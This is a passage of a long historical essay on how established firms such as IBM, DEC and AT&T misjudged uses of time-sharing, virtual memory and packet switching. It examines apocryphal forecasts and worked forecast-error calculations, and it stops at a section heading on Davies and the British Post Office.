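# Why established technology firms misjudged the uses of computers, and what this says about forecasts of AI use

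## What counts as a wrong forecast of how a technology will be used?

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, people began to share one computer from many terminals, link computers into networks, and buy small computers of their own. Large firms already held the neighbouring markets: IBM in mainframe computers, AT&T in American telephone service, and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in minicomputers. Each was an incumbent, a firm or agency already established in the market or function that a new technology may change. A common view in business history is that these incumbents misjudged how people would use the new systems. The question now is whether AI companies and governments are also misjudging how people will use AI.

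A use forecast is a prediction of what people will do with a technology, rather than what the technology will be able to do. To show that a firm's use forecast was wrong, a historian needs to know who made it, when, and what quantity it predicted. The popular evidence usually lacks some of these details.

The uses of computers are also hard to forecast because computers are a general-purpose technology, meaning one that serves many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions by its users. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed these three properties in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who use them to compare information technology with electricity, count a steady fall in the technology's cost to users as part of improvement. The National Science Board, in *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet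 as examples. It attributes sustained economic growth to technical improvements and inventions in the sectors that apply them, which reinforce each other.

Computers had all three properties early. According to IBM's history of its 700 series, customers used the first model, the 701 of 1952, for aerodynamic measurements, rocket engine designs and studies of the nitrogen molecule, and the company designed the next model for business. Within the decade, IBM's engineers had replaced cathode-ray memory with magnetic cores, and vacuum tubes with transistors. By 1958, a later machine in the series was helping to track an American satellite. Inventions by users are what make forecasting difficult. If customers think up many of the uses, the maker can't predict them from the machine's design, however well its engineers understand it.

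### The machines and networks

A mainframe was a large central computer that often cost millions of dollars. Corporations and government departments kept mainframes in their own rooms, with staff to run them. A minicomputer was smaller and cheaper, about the size of a refrigerator. *Computer pioneer Ken Olsen dies at age 84* (Tessler, 2011) credits DEC with a central role in creating the market for minicomputers, which were sold to scientists and engineers who didn't need a mainframe.

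Most early mainframes used batch processing, which meant they ran jobs one after another from a queue and users could not interact with the machine during the run. A programmer handed in a deck of punched cards and came back later, perhaps the next day, for a printout. One mistyped card could mean correcting the deck and submitting it again. With time-sharing, many people at terminals use one computer at once, and the computer switches rapidly between their programs. People type and think slowly compared with a processor, so the machine can serve dozens of them in turn while each has the impression of working alone.

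Telephone networks used circuit switching, which reserves a line for the whole call. This suits conversation better than computer traffic, since a terminal may send a short burst of data and then nothing for a minute, leaving the line idle. Packet switching cuts data into small addressed blocks that travel separately over shared lines. Each switch along the way reads the address and picks the next link, and the receiving computer puts the blocks back in order. Because the lines are shared, blocks sometimes have to wait.

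### Four kinds of forecast

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do by a given date. A cost forecast predicts its price, a use forecast what people will do with it, and a demand forecast how much of it they will buy. The same person can do well on one and badly on another. Gordon Bell, who ran engineering at DEC for more than twenty years, reviewed his own record in *The Folly of Prediction*, a talk from the late 1990s. In a 1972 lecture at MIT, he had correctly predicted that a whole computer would one day fit on a chip (a capability forecast) and that every decade would bring a cheaper class of machine (a cost forecast). But he also expected progress in semiconductors to level off after six years, and it was still strong a quarter of a century later.

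Demand forecasts deserve particular suspicion because they usually depend on an unstated forecast of use. According to a recollection in *Three digital computers*, a mailing-list post, the British scientist Douglas Hartree told an acquaintance around 1951 that three computers then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. Three machines may have been nearly enough for the calculations scientists were then doing by hand, but it was a mistake to assume that people would never want any other kind.

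A firm can also lose a market without having made a wrong forecast. It may have foreseen the new use but declined to act, because the new product would have cut into sales of the old one or because a regulator stood in the way. Or it may have acted but built a poor product. Distinguishing these cases from a real misjudgement requires evidence from before the outcome, such as plans, minutes, market estimates and the reasons managers gave at the time. According to Tessler, for example, DEC was late to recognise the popularity of personal computers and never recovered with its own line of them, but sales figures alone would not show whether the cause was a lack of foresight, caution or poor execution.

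Ignoring good advice can sometimes also involve a wrong forecast. In 1947 the makers of the UNIVAC, a rival computer, signed a contract with the insurer Prudential, and IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson Sr., ordered his engineers to design something better. They proposed a machine that stored data on magnetic tape. *The Entrance of IBM*, a chapter of the online History of Computer Communications, reports that Watson was committed to punched cards and the proposal went nowhere. He ignored the engineers' advice partly because of his own mistaken forecast of how computers would be used. According to his son's memoir, which the chapter quotes, he at first believed that punch-card machines and giant computers belonged to separate realms. An account of what IBM expected in this case therefore needs to specify who at IBM expected it.

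### Measuring the error

Where a forecast contains a number, the forecast ratio gives the size of the mistake:

forecast ratio = actual figure ÷ forecast figure

If we divide actual sales by forecast sales, a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. Suppose one firm expects to sell 2,000 terminals and sells 20,000, while another expects to sell 20,000 and sells 2,000. Their ratios are 10 and 0.1. Both forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten, but 10 is much further from 1 than 0.1 is. The mean of the two ratios is therefore 5.05, which wrongly suggests that forecasts were generally about five times too low.

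Taking the logarithm removes the distortion. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 0.1 is −1, so the two errors are equal in size, opposite in sign, and average to zero. A perfect forecast scores 0, and each unit above or below 0 is an error of a factor of ten.

The ratio has two limitations. First, a ratio above 1 does not always mean that the forecaster was too pessimistic. In 1960 Bell thought speech recognition was a twenty-year problem, and he later called it a forty-year one. The ratio is 2, but underestimating a waiting time (or a cost) is optimistic. Second, and more seriously for this subject, many forecasts of use contain no number. If a firm predicts that word processing will take up a tenth of computer time and the real share is half, the ratio is 5 and the method works. But firms mostly just named some uses, and those forecasts have to be judged by comparing, in words,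 the uses they named with the ones that came to fill the machines' time.

### Watson and the five computers

"I think there is a world market for maybe five computers" is probably the most famous bad forecast in the history of technology. Writers usually attribute it to Thomas Watson Sr. in 1943, but there is no good evidence that he said it. Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, reports in *Our Daily Bleg* finding no instance before a 1981 book of misguided predictions, and names the speaker as Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr. The IEEE Computer Society includes the remark in its biography of Watson Sr. but notes that it is "probably apocryphal". Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, also doubted it when he checked six famous technology quotations for *USA Today*. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that only one of the six proved genuine.

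IBM's own explanation, which Shapiro reprints, is that somebody garbled a speech Watson Jr. gave at the company's annual stockholders' meeting on April 28, 1953. He described how IBM's people had taken a paper plan of the 701 to some 20 potential customers, expecting orders for five machines, and came home with orders for 18. The five was what IBM expected from one sales trip for one model, and Watson Jr. mentioned it because the trip had gone so much better than that.

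IBM's published history of the 700 series supports the general picture but differs on how fast the orders came. According to that history, Watson Sr. announced the machine to shareholders in April 1952, ten government and defence customers had ordered it by the following month, and the total approached 20 a few months later. In both accounts, the orders came before the speech. Watson Sr. could have made some such remark privately in 1943 without anyone recording it, but a quotation with no trace for 38 years isn't evidence of what IBM expected.

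IBM's sales party hoped for five orders for the 701. The 18 orders IBM received give a forecast ratio of 3.6, or 0.56 on the logarithmic scale. But History of Computer Communications relates that James Birkenstock and Cuthbert Hurd, the two employees who had recommended building the machine, believed they could find customers for thirty. Measured against their forecast, the same 18 orders give a ratio of 0.6, or −0.22 on the logarithmic scale. The first forecast covered a single sales trip, while the second covered the prospects of the whole project. Still, someone could argue either that IBM underestimated demand for the 701 or that it overestimated it, depending on which forecast they cited.

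Not everyone foresaw the demand for computers. *History of Computer Communications* also cites a 1963 *Business Week* article, which said the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten giant machines would meet everybody's needs. This too is a recollection, printed thirteen years later, but it at least has a date and a page number.

### Olsen and the computer in the home

Writers attribute the second quotation to Ken Olsen, the co-founder and head of DEC, who supposedly saw "no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home". They usually say that he made the remark at a 1977 convention of the World Future Society in Boston, and the fact-checking site Snopes relays a claim that *Time* magazine spread it. In *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Shapiro (2016) reported finding no record of the remark from 1977 or soon after,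 in *Time* or anywhere else.

O'Toole (2016), replying under the same title, traced the line's popularity to *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 compendium of expert errors by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky. Their footnote cites only David Ahl, whom they interviewed in 1982. Ahl had an interest in the matter, because he had once proposed that DEC sell a personal computer and the plan failed for lack of Olsen's support. A history of Silicon Valley serialised in October 1984 also relies on Ahl's recollection, but it has Olsen making much the same remark at a meeting of DEC's operations committee where Ahl was presenting that plan. Olsen may have said it twice, or a single remark may have been remembered in two settings. O'Toole (2017) announced a fuller investigation that drew on citations in *Creative Computing*, but Ahl had founded that magazine, so those citations may also trace back to him.

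Olsen objected to how people interpreted the remark more than he denied making it. In January 2000 he told Edgar Schein, who was writing a history of DEC, that the usual interpretation was ridiculous, because he had kept computers at home almost from the start and his wife played Scrabble on time-sharing machines. He said he had rejected the idea of a computer that ran the household in every detail, so that a person who took food from the refrigerator at night would have to enter it into the machine. Snopes accepts this explanation and classifies the popular version as a legend, but assumes that Olsen made the remark. The Centre for Computing History gives a different explanation, that he was apparently trying to keep his staff focused on DEC's large computers, in which case the remark was closer to an instruction than a forecast.

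Olsen gave his account 23 years after the event and had a reputation to protect, which makes it somewhat less credible. Bell, who worked under Olsen, contradicts it. He states flatly that Olsen predicted in 1977 that home computers would have no market, and adds that by then he had been studying home use among DEC colleagues for about ten years. Bell's testimony is weaker, however, because he also repeats the Watson line as fact in the same talk.

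Olsen probably did say something dismissive about computers in the home, but the date, place and meaning remain unconfirmed, and the sentence is too weak to establish what DEC expected. In 1983, according to an extract that O'Toole found but had not yet checked on paper, Olsen told *Business Week* that the personal computer "will fall flat on its face in business", because users wanted to share files and to have several people on one system. This is a better example of a use forecast because it names a setting, gives a reason and could be proved wrong by events.

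### What lists of bad predictions leave out

Both quotations still appear in lists such as the University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers*, which gives each with a name and job title but without any caveat about its authenticity. Both trace back to books of mistaken predictions. Compilers of such books want errors, preferably short ones by important people, so they have little reason to look closely at a quotation that fits.

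Checking every entry would not fix a deeper problem, selection bias, in which the way the compiler picks the cases determines the conclusion in advance. Suppose the errors in a thousand demand forecasts scatter evenly around zero on a logarithmic scale, so that the forecasters as a group lean neither high nor low. In a list of only the twenty worst underestimates, every expert would seem to lack foresight, and the list would be the same whether the other 980 forecasts were excellent or terrible. Such a list can show that a certain kind of error happens, but not how often, or whether incumbents make it more than others do. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once one knows it, then makes the entries look sillier than they were.

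The remedy is to choose a set of forecasts before looking at how they turned out, and to count all of them. Experts can still do badly by this measure, as a small example from Bell shows. In 1969 the US Naval Supply Command asked a panel of experts to forecast the next fifteen years of computing. By Bell's account, most of their predictions were wrong and a few were right, and some described products already on sale as future ones.

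In 2004, Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho systematically reviewed expectations for computers published from the mid-1940s to 1964, to test whether people had guessed too low, as the Watson legend suggests, or too high, as market forecasts tend to. They concluded that experts did fail to see how computers would change people's lives, but only before 1950. The IT History Society, in *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, summarises their three phases as pessimism in the 1940s, wild optimism in the 1950s and realism from 1958. Published opinion is not the same as what a firm's managers believed when they set a budget, and enthusiasts may well have published more than doubters did. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry never understood what it had. By 1964, when IBM announced its System/360 line of mainframes, the industry was already convinced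 that computers would sell, but it was still unclear how people would want to use them.

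## Why did IBM leave time-sharing out of its main computer line?

When IBM announced the System/360 on April 7, 1964, no machine in the line had the address-translation hardware that MIT's programmers wanted for time-sharing. IBM left it out even though its engineers had known about the MIT work for years. Varian (1997) reconstructs the dispute in *VM and the VM Community* from participants' letters and documents. She writes that IBM had given MIT a computer in the 1950s, replaced it whenever a bigger model came out, and kept a liaison office in MIT's Computation Center.

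The proposal went back to a memo of January 1, 1959, by John McCarthy, a young MIT professor. In *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709*, McCarthy (1959) estimated that time-sharing would make it about five times quicker to solve a problem, but he called this a guess. A later section, *The Problem of a Time-Sharing Operator System*, explains that the machine would have to run a changing mix of programs, most of them containing errors. It would need a way to divide memory among them, stop a program stuck in a loop, and keep a faulty program from overwriting the others. McCarthy wrote in his closing summary that IBM's cooperation was very important and that developing the idea should benefit IBM.

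Van Vleck (2025), in *Project MAC*, reports that an MIT committee visited computer makers before its report of April 1961 and found none interested in offering a time-sharing system. Fernando Corbató, who ran the Computation Center day to day, decided to show that time-sharing could work. He and two of his programmers, Marjorie Daggett and Robert Daley, built the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) and demonstrated it on an IBM 709 in November 1961. That version served four typewriter terminals and stored waiting programs on magnetic tape, according to Walden and Van Vleck (2011) in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*. The system was called "compatible" because the machine could still run ordinary batch jobs in the background.

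Government money then turned the demonstration into a large programme. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked on time-sharing, to fund computing research. ARPA gave MIT $2.22 million to start Project MAC in July 1963, and Van Vleck cites an estimate of about $25 million for the years to 1970. Project MAC planned from the start to build a successor to CTSS, later named Multics, and needed a new computer to run it on.

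### How one machine serves many users

CTSS kept a control program, the supervisor, permanently in memory. A clock interrupted each user's program after a short burst of work. The supervisor then saved the processor's registers so that the program could later resume at the same point. If the next user's program needed the space, the supervisor copied the interrupted program out to a magnetic drum or disk. It then loaded the next program, restored that program's registers and let it run.

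By 1963 MIT was running CTSS on a later IBM model, which became the 7094. IBM had modified the machine by special order, adding a second bank of memory as well as the clock. It also added registers that kept each program within its own area of memory and adjusted the program's addresses to match where the supervisor had loaded it. If a user's program tried a forbidden instruction, such as operating a tape drive directly, control passed to the supervisor.

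A small calculation shows how many people such a machine could serve. Walden and Van Vleck put the 7094's speed at about 350,000 instructions a second and its capacity under CTSS at about 30 users. Suppose that each user pauses for 30 seconds between commands, that a command takes 105,000 instructions (0.3 seconds), and that swapping one program out and another in takes a further 0.3 seconds, during which the processor is idle. Each command then occupies the machine for 0.6 seconds:

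- 30 users × 0.6 seconds = 18 seconds of work per round of commands, which fits easily into the pauses
- 60 users × 0.6 seconds = 36 seconds, so the average user must wait at least 6 seconds for each reply

In this example the machine spends half its busy time moving programs rather than running them. Virtual memory could reduce that waste. It divides each program into pages of a fixed size and keeps in main memory only the pages currently in use. Hardware translates every address in the program into a real location using a table. With pages of 4,096 bytes, address 10,000 lies 1,808 bytes into page 2 (counting from page 0). If the table shows that page 2 now begins at location 28,672, the hardware goes to location 30,480. If the page is missing from main memory, the hardware interrupts the program while the supervisor fetches it. If only a quarter of each program has to move, the swap takes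 0.075 seconds, and a round of commands from 60 users takes 22.5 seconds instead of 36.

### IBM's refusal and MIT's choice of General Electric

In February 1963, MIT engineers met Fred Brooks and Gene Amdahl, two leading designers of the System/360, at a conference of SHARE, the association of IBM's customers. According to VM Workshop's *50 Years of Mainframe Virtualization* (2022), MIT asked for a machine designed for time-sharing, and IBM wanted MIT to take the general-purpose line it was about to announce. Varian reports a strong belief inside IBM that time-sharing would never amount to anything and that customers needed faster batch processing. This forecast of how computers would be used was wrong, but Varian cites no document showing that IBM held it, and many of her informants were people at IBM who had argued for time-sharing.

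She also says that Gerry Blaauw, another System/360 designer, had done a preliminary design for address translation, but IBM left it out because the project was risky enough without it. A manager could have made that decision while expecting time-sharing to succeed.

According to Watts Humphrey, a director on IBM's corporate staff in 1964, Amdahl objected that IBM didn't need virtual memory because it would just build bigger physical memories. Humphrey recalled this decades later in the Computer History Museum's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 6*. He was paraphrasing a colleague he had disagreed with, and his memory for detail was imperfect. For example, he gives the wrong date, April 4, for the System/360 announcement.

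The argument had considerable merit. Memories were growing, and a program that stays in main memory needs no swapping. Address translation adds a step to every memory reference, and fetching a missing page from a drum takes thousands of times longer than reading memory. Engineers also had little experience with virtual memory, and the best-known machine that used it, the British Ferranti Atlas, was not working well. Les Comeau, an IBM engineer who favoured time-sharing, later wrote that nobody setting IBM's direction on virtual memory knew why Atlas was working badly.

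But the memory sizes of 1964 didn't support Amdahl's view. A CTSS user's program could fill a bank of 32,000 words, so keeping 30 full-sized programs in memory would have taken 30 banks. MIT's machine had two, one for users and one for the supervisor. People who get more memory also tend to write bigger programs. And a larger memory didn't solve the problem of relocation. A running System/360 program held real addresses, so the supervisor couldn't simply swap it out and bring it back to a different place in memory.

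MIT objected more strongly after the announcement. Within days, Amdahl came to Cambridge to meet Corbató, and Varian thinks the visit made matters worse. That summer Corbató published a severe analysis of the System/360's weaknesses for time-sharing. He also told SHARE that the programming language FORTRAN had probably multiplied the number of computer users by ten, and that time-sharing would do at least as much.

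IBM eventually bid for the Multics contract, offering a System/360 with an added translation unit called the "Blaauw Box". In August 1964 Project MAC chose General Electric (GE) instead, and Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, joined the project that November. MIT said it wanted a mainstream product, so that others could easily buy a machine to run Multics. This reason is not wholly convincing, since VM Workshop describes the GE machine as a prototype too. Varian says people generally believed that annoyance with IBM's attitude also played a part.

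### The Model 67 and its software

By Humphrey's account, pressure from the sales force made IBM change course. In November 1964 Vincent Learson, a senior executive, called him to a Saturday meeting where the marketing managers were badly frightened. They believed that IBM's ten largest accounts, including Bell Labs and General Motors, were leaning towards Multics and that the rest of the market might follow. The next bid was due at Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's defence research centre. Humphrey gathered a team of architects, engineers and programmers on the grounds of IBM's research laboratory and told them to work through the weekend. After about four days they had a design for what became the System/360 Model 67, an existing model with the Blaauw Box added.

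Varian confirms the account of the task force and the house. But she also cites a specification of the translation hardware that Blaauw had written in June, so the team had earlier work to build on. IBM had a workable design all along and acted when important customers began to leave. Humphrey does not describe any new study of how people would use time-sharing.

Lincoln Laboratory accepted the bid. General Motors, which wanted time-sharing for designing cars on graphic displays, then demanded a larger virtual memory than the new design provided. The programmers estimated that this would add three months to the schedule, and Humphrey said that, "like a dummy", he believed them. IBM announced the Model 67 and an ambitious operating system called TSS (Time Sharing System) in August 1965. It shipped the first machine in May 1966, according to IBM (2005).

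By November 1966, IBM was publicly optimistic about time-sharing. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*, citing a trade-magazine article from that month, reports that the company expected time-sharing to make up 30 percent of the computer market. GE's forecast was more than twice as high. The chapter gives neither a target date for IBM's figure nor its unit (machines or revenue), so nobody can calculate a forecast ratio for it. The figure does show how far IBM's stated view had moved in about two years.

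TSS was unreliable for its early users. People at Lincoln Laboratory said that it took ten minutes after a restart to log on the first user, and that on average it crashed sooner than that. Humphrey recalled in the Computer History Museum's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10* that TSS came out six or seven months late, not the three months forecast. The forecast ratio for the delay is therefore between 2 and 2.3, so the forecast was too optimistic. He added that TSS was incompatible with the rest of the System/360, that IBM's division presidents cancelled it over his objection, and that it cost about $30 million. His figures are all from memory. He described a single shutdown, but Varian's dated evidence shows that IBM withdrew its commitment to TSS in February 1968, restored it in April 1969 after customers protested, and ended it for good in May 1971.

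Multics was no easier to build. Van Vleck estimates that it took about twice the time and money its builders expected, and it did not open to all of MIT's computer-centre customers until October 1969. The engineers who thought in 1964 that address translation would endanger the System/360 were right about the difficulty.

### A small group in Cambridge

The time-sharing system that did work on the Model 67 came from a part of IBM that had not been assigned to build one. Norman Rasmussen ran the company's Cambridge Scientific Center, in the same building as Project MAC. He doubted that TSS would succeed, and in late 1964 he let Robert Creasy, who had helped to write CTSS at MIT, start an alternative. They presented it as research into how programs behave in virtual memory. IBM had given MIT a machine but kept the night shift for itself, and Rasmussen paid for much of the project by selling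 those hours to IBM's hardware developers, who badly needed them.

Creasy and Comeau split the system into two programs. A control program gave each user a virtual machine, a simulated System/360 that appeared to have its own processor, memory and disks. Each virtual machine ran a simple operating system, later called CMS, that had to serve only one person because the control program handled the difficult work of sharing the computer. The two teams could write their programs separately, using IBM's published description of the System/360 as the interface between them.

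The first version, CP-40, went into regular use in January 1967 on a modified Model 40. The group also learned from it about thrashing, in which a machine with too little memory spends nearly all its time fetching pages instead of running programs. Comeau later concluded that thrashing had been the main problem with the Atlas.

CP-67, the version for the Model 67, reached Lincoln Laboratory the same spring. The head of the laboratory's computer centre had watched a Cambridge programmer start it and get the terminals working in under a minute, and told IBM he wanted it. Lynn Wheeler, who worked on the system as a student and later joined the Cambridge group, recalls in his *List of Archived Posts* that in a benchmark, CP-67 with 35 users gave better throughput and response than TSS with four. Wheeler is a partisan of CP-67 writing from memory, but the laboratory's switch to the system supports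 his account.

The IBM division responsible for TSS nevertheless tried through 1967 and early 1968 to get CP-67 stopped, according to Richard Bayles, one of CP-67's designers. He credits its survival to vocal customers and to the division's own delays. CP-67 eventually ran on 44 processors, about a quarter of them inside IBM, and a late version supported 60 users on one Model 67. Creasy thought it mattered that the group was building a system for its own use, with no schedule to meet. TSS had to satisfy contracts with demanding customers, so its failure doesn't show that IBM's main programming staff were less able.

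### What the experiments found

When IBM made its decision in 1964, no controlled comparison of time-sharing and batch processing existed. Critics argued that time-sharing wasted expensive machine time and would make programmers careless. Supporters replied that savings in programmers' time would more than cover the cost. Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported what they believed were the first controlled tests in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (1966). They worked at the System Development Corporation, a California firm that had its own time-sharing system, and ARPA paid for the research.

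In the larger experiment, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs. One solved algebraic equations typed at a terminal, and the other found the only path through a maze of 400 cells. Each person debugged one program online, at a terminal of the time-sharing system, and the other offline, by handing in a written request and waiting two hours for the result. Half of them did the algebra online and the maze offline, and the other half did the reverse. The averages were:

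| | Algebra, online | Algebra, offline | Maze, online | Maze, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent debugging | 34.5 | 50.2 | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Processor time (seconds) | 1,266 | 907 | 229 | 191 |

The maze result strongly favours the supporters' case. Working online saved 8.3 hours of a programmer's time and used 38 more seconds of processor time. For online work to be more expensive overall, a computer would have had to cost nearly 800 times as much per hour as a programmer, although this calculation excludes the time the machine spent idle or swapping.

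The algebra result is much weaker than it looks. The slowest programmer took 170 hours, and the published averages and spreads imply that this person was working offline. Without that programmer, the offline average falls to about 26 hours, less than the online average. The difference in hours was not statistically significant in the raw scores, and reached the 0.025 level only after the researchers transformed the scores and adjusted for coding skill. The difference in processor time was never significant.

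In a second experiment, with nine trainees, the online group again took fewer hours. It also used less processor time, whereas in the first experiment the online group had used more. Neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level (0.13 for hours and 0.08 for processor time).

The design had other weaknesses, several of which Sackman and colleagues acknowledged when they published the work in a journal in 1968. They had simulated the offline condition on a time-sharing machine, at a single site. The hours included the two-hour waits for batch results, so the time saved on the maze task equals about four waits. The researchers thought the advantage of time-sharing might vanish if batch results came back at once, though the trainees' results suggested otherwise. But most real batch systems took longer than two hours to return results, so the experiment may have understated what programmers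 would gain. The computer scientist Butler Lampson criticised an earlier report of the first experiment in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, mainly for not considering what its numbers meant.

The study became famous for a different figure, the 28-to-1 ratio between the slowest and fastest programmers on the algebra problem. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, points out that this ratio combines online and offline workers. Separating them cuts the ratio to 14, and leaving out the people who wrote in low-level assembly language cuts it to 9.5. Differences that large among so few people can easily hide the effect of the computer system. The experiments gave some support to time-sharing and none to the fear that it would make programmers worse, but they could not have settled what a manufacturer should build.

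### Which part of IBM's view was wrong

IBM mistakenly believed that people mainly needed faster batch processing. They wanted to work with the computer directly, and IBM's own staff came to agree. In *VM/370*, a 1979 overview in IBM's technical journal, Seawright and MacKinnon wrote that interactive systems could make professionals more productive. The VM/370 system succeeded CP-67, and IBM dates its announcement to August 2, 1972.

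IBM was also slow to accept virtual memory. It announced the System/370, the successor to the System/360, in June 1970 without address translation, the hardware that virtual memory relies on, and did not tell customers until May 1971 that the whole line would have it. Amdahl was right that physical memory would grow, but wrong that this would make virtual memory unnecessary. Programs grew too, and address translation remained useful for keeping them out of each other's memory.

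Leaving time-sharing out in 1964 did IBM little visible commercial harm. According to History of Computer Communications, the company made between 69 and 80 percent of computer sales in every year from 1961 to 1967. GE sold most of its computer business to Honeywell in 1970, and Multics went on to run at only a little over 80 sites. These figures don't show whether the marketing managers who expected the whole market to follow Multics had overestimated the danger, or whether the Model 67 kept important customers from leaving.

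Selling time on shared machines as a separate business had some success, but less than interactive computing itself. Former Lincoln Laboratory, Union Carbide and IBM employees founded two companies in 1968 to sell services based on CP-67. Bayles, who joined one of them, recalled that the two companies came to own about half of all the Model 67s in use. But such services did not replace computers on companies' own premises. History of Computer Communications attributes this to telephone line charges, which made the service unprofitable once a terminal was more than about a hundred miles from the computer.

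## Why did telephone companies refuse packet switching but back the videophone?

The line charges that held back commercial time-sharing came from a telephone network designed for conversation. *Not Invented Here* (2019) reprints a computer-network pioneer's recollection of asking AT&T, during a panel discussion, for a better way to connect computers. AT&T recommended the telephone. The pioneer objected that a call took twenty-five seconds to dial and was billed for at least three minutes, when the data took only fifty milliseconds to send. The customer therefore paid for 3,600 times as much connection time as the data needed.

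Packet switching removes most of this waste. Paul Baran and Donald Davies worked it out independently in the 1960s. Baran was at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and Davies was at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The telephone companies in both countries responded badly. Yet during the same years AT&T was predicting enormous growth in data traffic and preparing to sell a videophone.

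### Baran's design

Baran wanted American commanders to be able to communicate after a nuclear attack, so that nobody would feel pressed to fire first. AT&T's long-distance network sent calls through a small number of switching centres. RAND's simulations showed that an attack on American missiles and bombers would disable the network through collateral damage alone. In *The Beginnings of Packet Switching* (2002), Baran describes his alternative, a mesh with no centre. If the mesh had about three times the minimum number of links needed to connect its switching nodes, almost any surviving node could still reach the other survivors.

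Messages in such a mesh may pass through many nodes. An analogue telephone signal picked up noise and distortion on every link, and AT&T allowed no more than five links in a row. A digital node can read the incoming ones and zeros and send out a clean copy, so Baran designed everything to be digital, including speech.

Equipment at the edge of the network cuts the data into blocks of 1,024 bits. Each block carries the addresses of its sender and receiver, a serial number that shows its place in the sequence, and a count that goes up by one whenever a node passes the block on. The nodes use these counts to find routes. If blocks from Boston reach a node in Denver with a count of 4 on its eastern link and 9 on its southern link, the eastern route is shorter, so the node sends its traffic for Boston that way. If the eastern link is busy or destroyed, the node immediately tries the next best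 one, which is why Baran compared the block to a hot potato.

Each node keeps a copy of a block until the next node confirms that it arrived without errors. Sharla Boehm, a RAND programmer, simulated the sudden destruction of half the network and found that the surviving half was routing traffic effectively again in less than a second.

### What a reserved line wastes

Baran also had an economic argument that did not depend on war. In a 1962 paper, which History of Computer Communications' *Paul Baran* quotes, he wrote that people who need a service only intermittently should share it, and that digital communication is highly intermittent. Suppose that 100 terminals each send or receive 2,400 bits a second when active, and are active 3 percent of the time:

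- Reserved circuits for all of them need 100 × 2,400 = 240,000 bits a second of capacity, and 97 percent of it is idle on average.
- The average traffic is only 100 × 0.03 × 2,400 = 7,200 bits a second.
- A shared line with room for ten active terminals needs 10 × 2,400 = 24,000 bits a second.

If the terminals are active independently, the binomial distribution gives about a 0.02 percent chance that more than ten are active at once. When that happens, blocks wait in the nodes until the line clears. The shared line does nearly the same work with a tenth of the capacity, a little of which is taken up by addresses and serial numbers. Sharing saves much less capacity for conversation, since each direction of a call is in use about half the time.

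Storing and forwarding blocks adds a short delay at every node. A block of 1,024 bits takes about 0.04 seconds to send over the shared line in this example, and would take less than a thousandth of a second at the 1.54 million bits a second Baran planned for.

### AT&T's answer

Baran gave at least 40 briefings on his plan. People who knew computers tended to find it workable, but AT&T was among the most negative. Baran told O'Neill (1990), in *An Interview with Paul Baran*, that one older AT&T engineer asked whether he really meant to open the switch before the traffic had reached the other end of the country. When Baran said yes, the engineer began explaining how a telephone works. Opening a switch during an analogue call cuts off the speaker, but in Baran's network the block has already passed through the switch, which is then free to carry someone else's.

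Bell Labs' analogue engineers agreed with headquarters, but its digital engineers had no trouble following Baran. Some of them were developing the T1 system, which put 24 digitised voice channels on existing copper wires, and Baran had taken his data rate from their work. Baran set up a meeting with AT&T's chief engineer at the house of Ed David, a Bell Labs executive who understood digital systems. Baran told Wired in 2001 that David explained the plan to the chief engineer almost entirely in the part numbers of Western Electric, AT&T's equipment manufacturer. AT&T therefore employed people who could judge the proposal correctly, but managers at headquarters regarded the digital staff as impractical and discounted what they said.

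The Air Force offered to pay. Baran told *Wired* that AT&T replied that the network wouldn't work and that, in any case, the company would not compete with itself. In the 1990 interview, however, he attributed a very similar reply to one AT&T manager, Jack Osterman, who said at the end of an exasperating session that the network had no chance of working and that AT&T would in any case refuse to help create "a competitor to ourselves". One manager's outburst may have become the company's official answer in the retelling. Nearly everything known about AT&T's side of these meetings comes from Baran, speaking 25 to 40 years later. He told *Wired* that he didn't believe anything about this history unless he could find it in documents from the time.

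If the quotation is roughly right, AT&T had two reasons for refusing, and neither was a forecast of how people would use the network. The first was that the network couldn't work. This was a forecast of capability, and it was wrong. It was less foolish than it sounds, because nobody had built such a network, RAND did not build prototypes, and AT&T had to keep new equipment compatible with decades of old equipment, which it usually replaced one unit at a time. The second reason was commercial. AT&T feared creating a competitor, which only made sense if the network might work.

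### Why Baran stopped the project

After AT&T refused, RAND formally recommended in 1965 that the Air Force go ahead with the plan without the company. A review committee under MITRE, a non-profit engineering organisation, found the network feasible and recommended building it.

The Department of Defense then ruled that a long-distance network belonged to its Defense Communications Agency (DCA), which the department had set up to take over communications from the separate armed services. Baran thought the DCA had almost no digital expertise and little interest in acquiring any. In 1966 he and Frank Eldridge, a former RAND colleague who had influence over Pentagon communications spending, agreed that the agency should not get the money. Baran feared the DCA would fail and people would say for the next ten years that packet switching had been tried and didn't work.

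The evidence for his low opinion of the DCA is again his own testimony, though he gave it freely and it explains a decision that ended his project. The government had the money and a favourable review, but the inventor advised against proceeding. The usual story, in which a short-sighted monopoly blocked the future internet, omits these facts.

### Davies and the British Post Office

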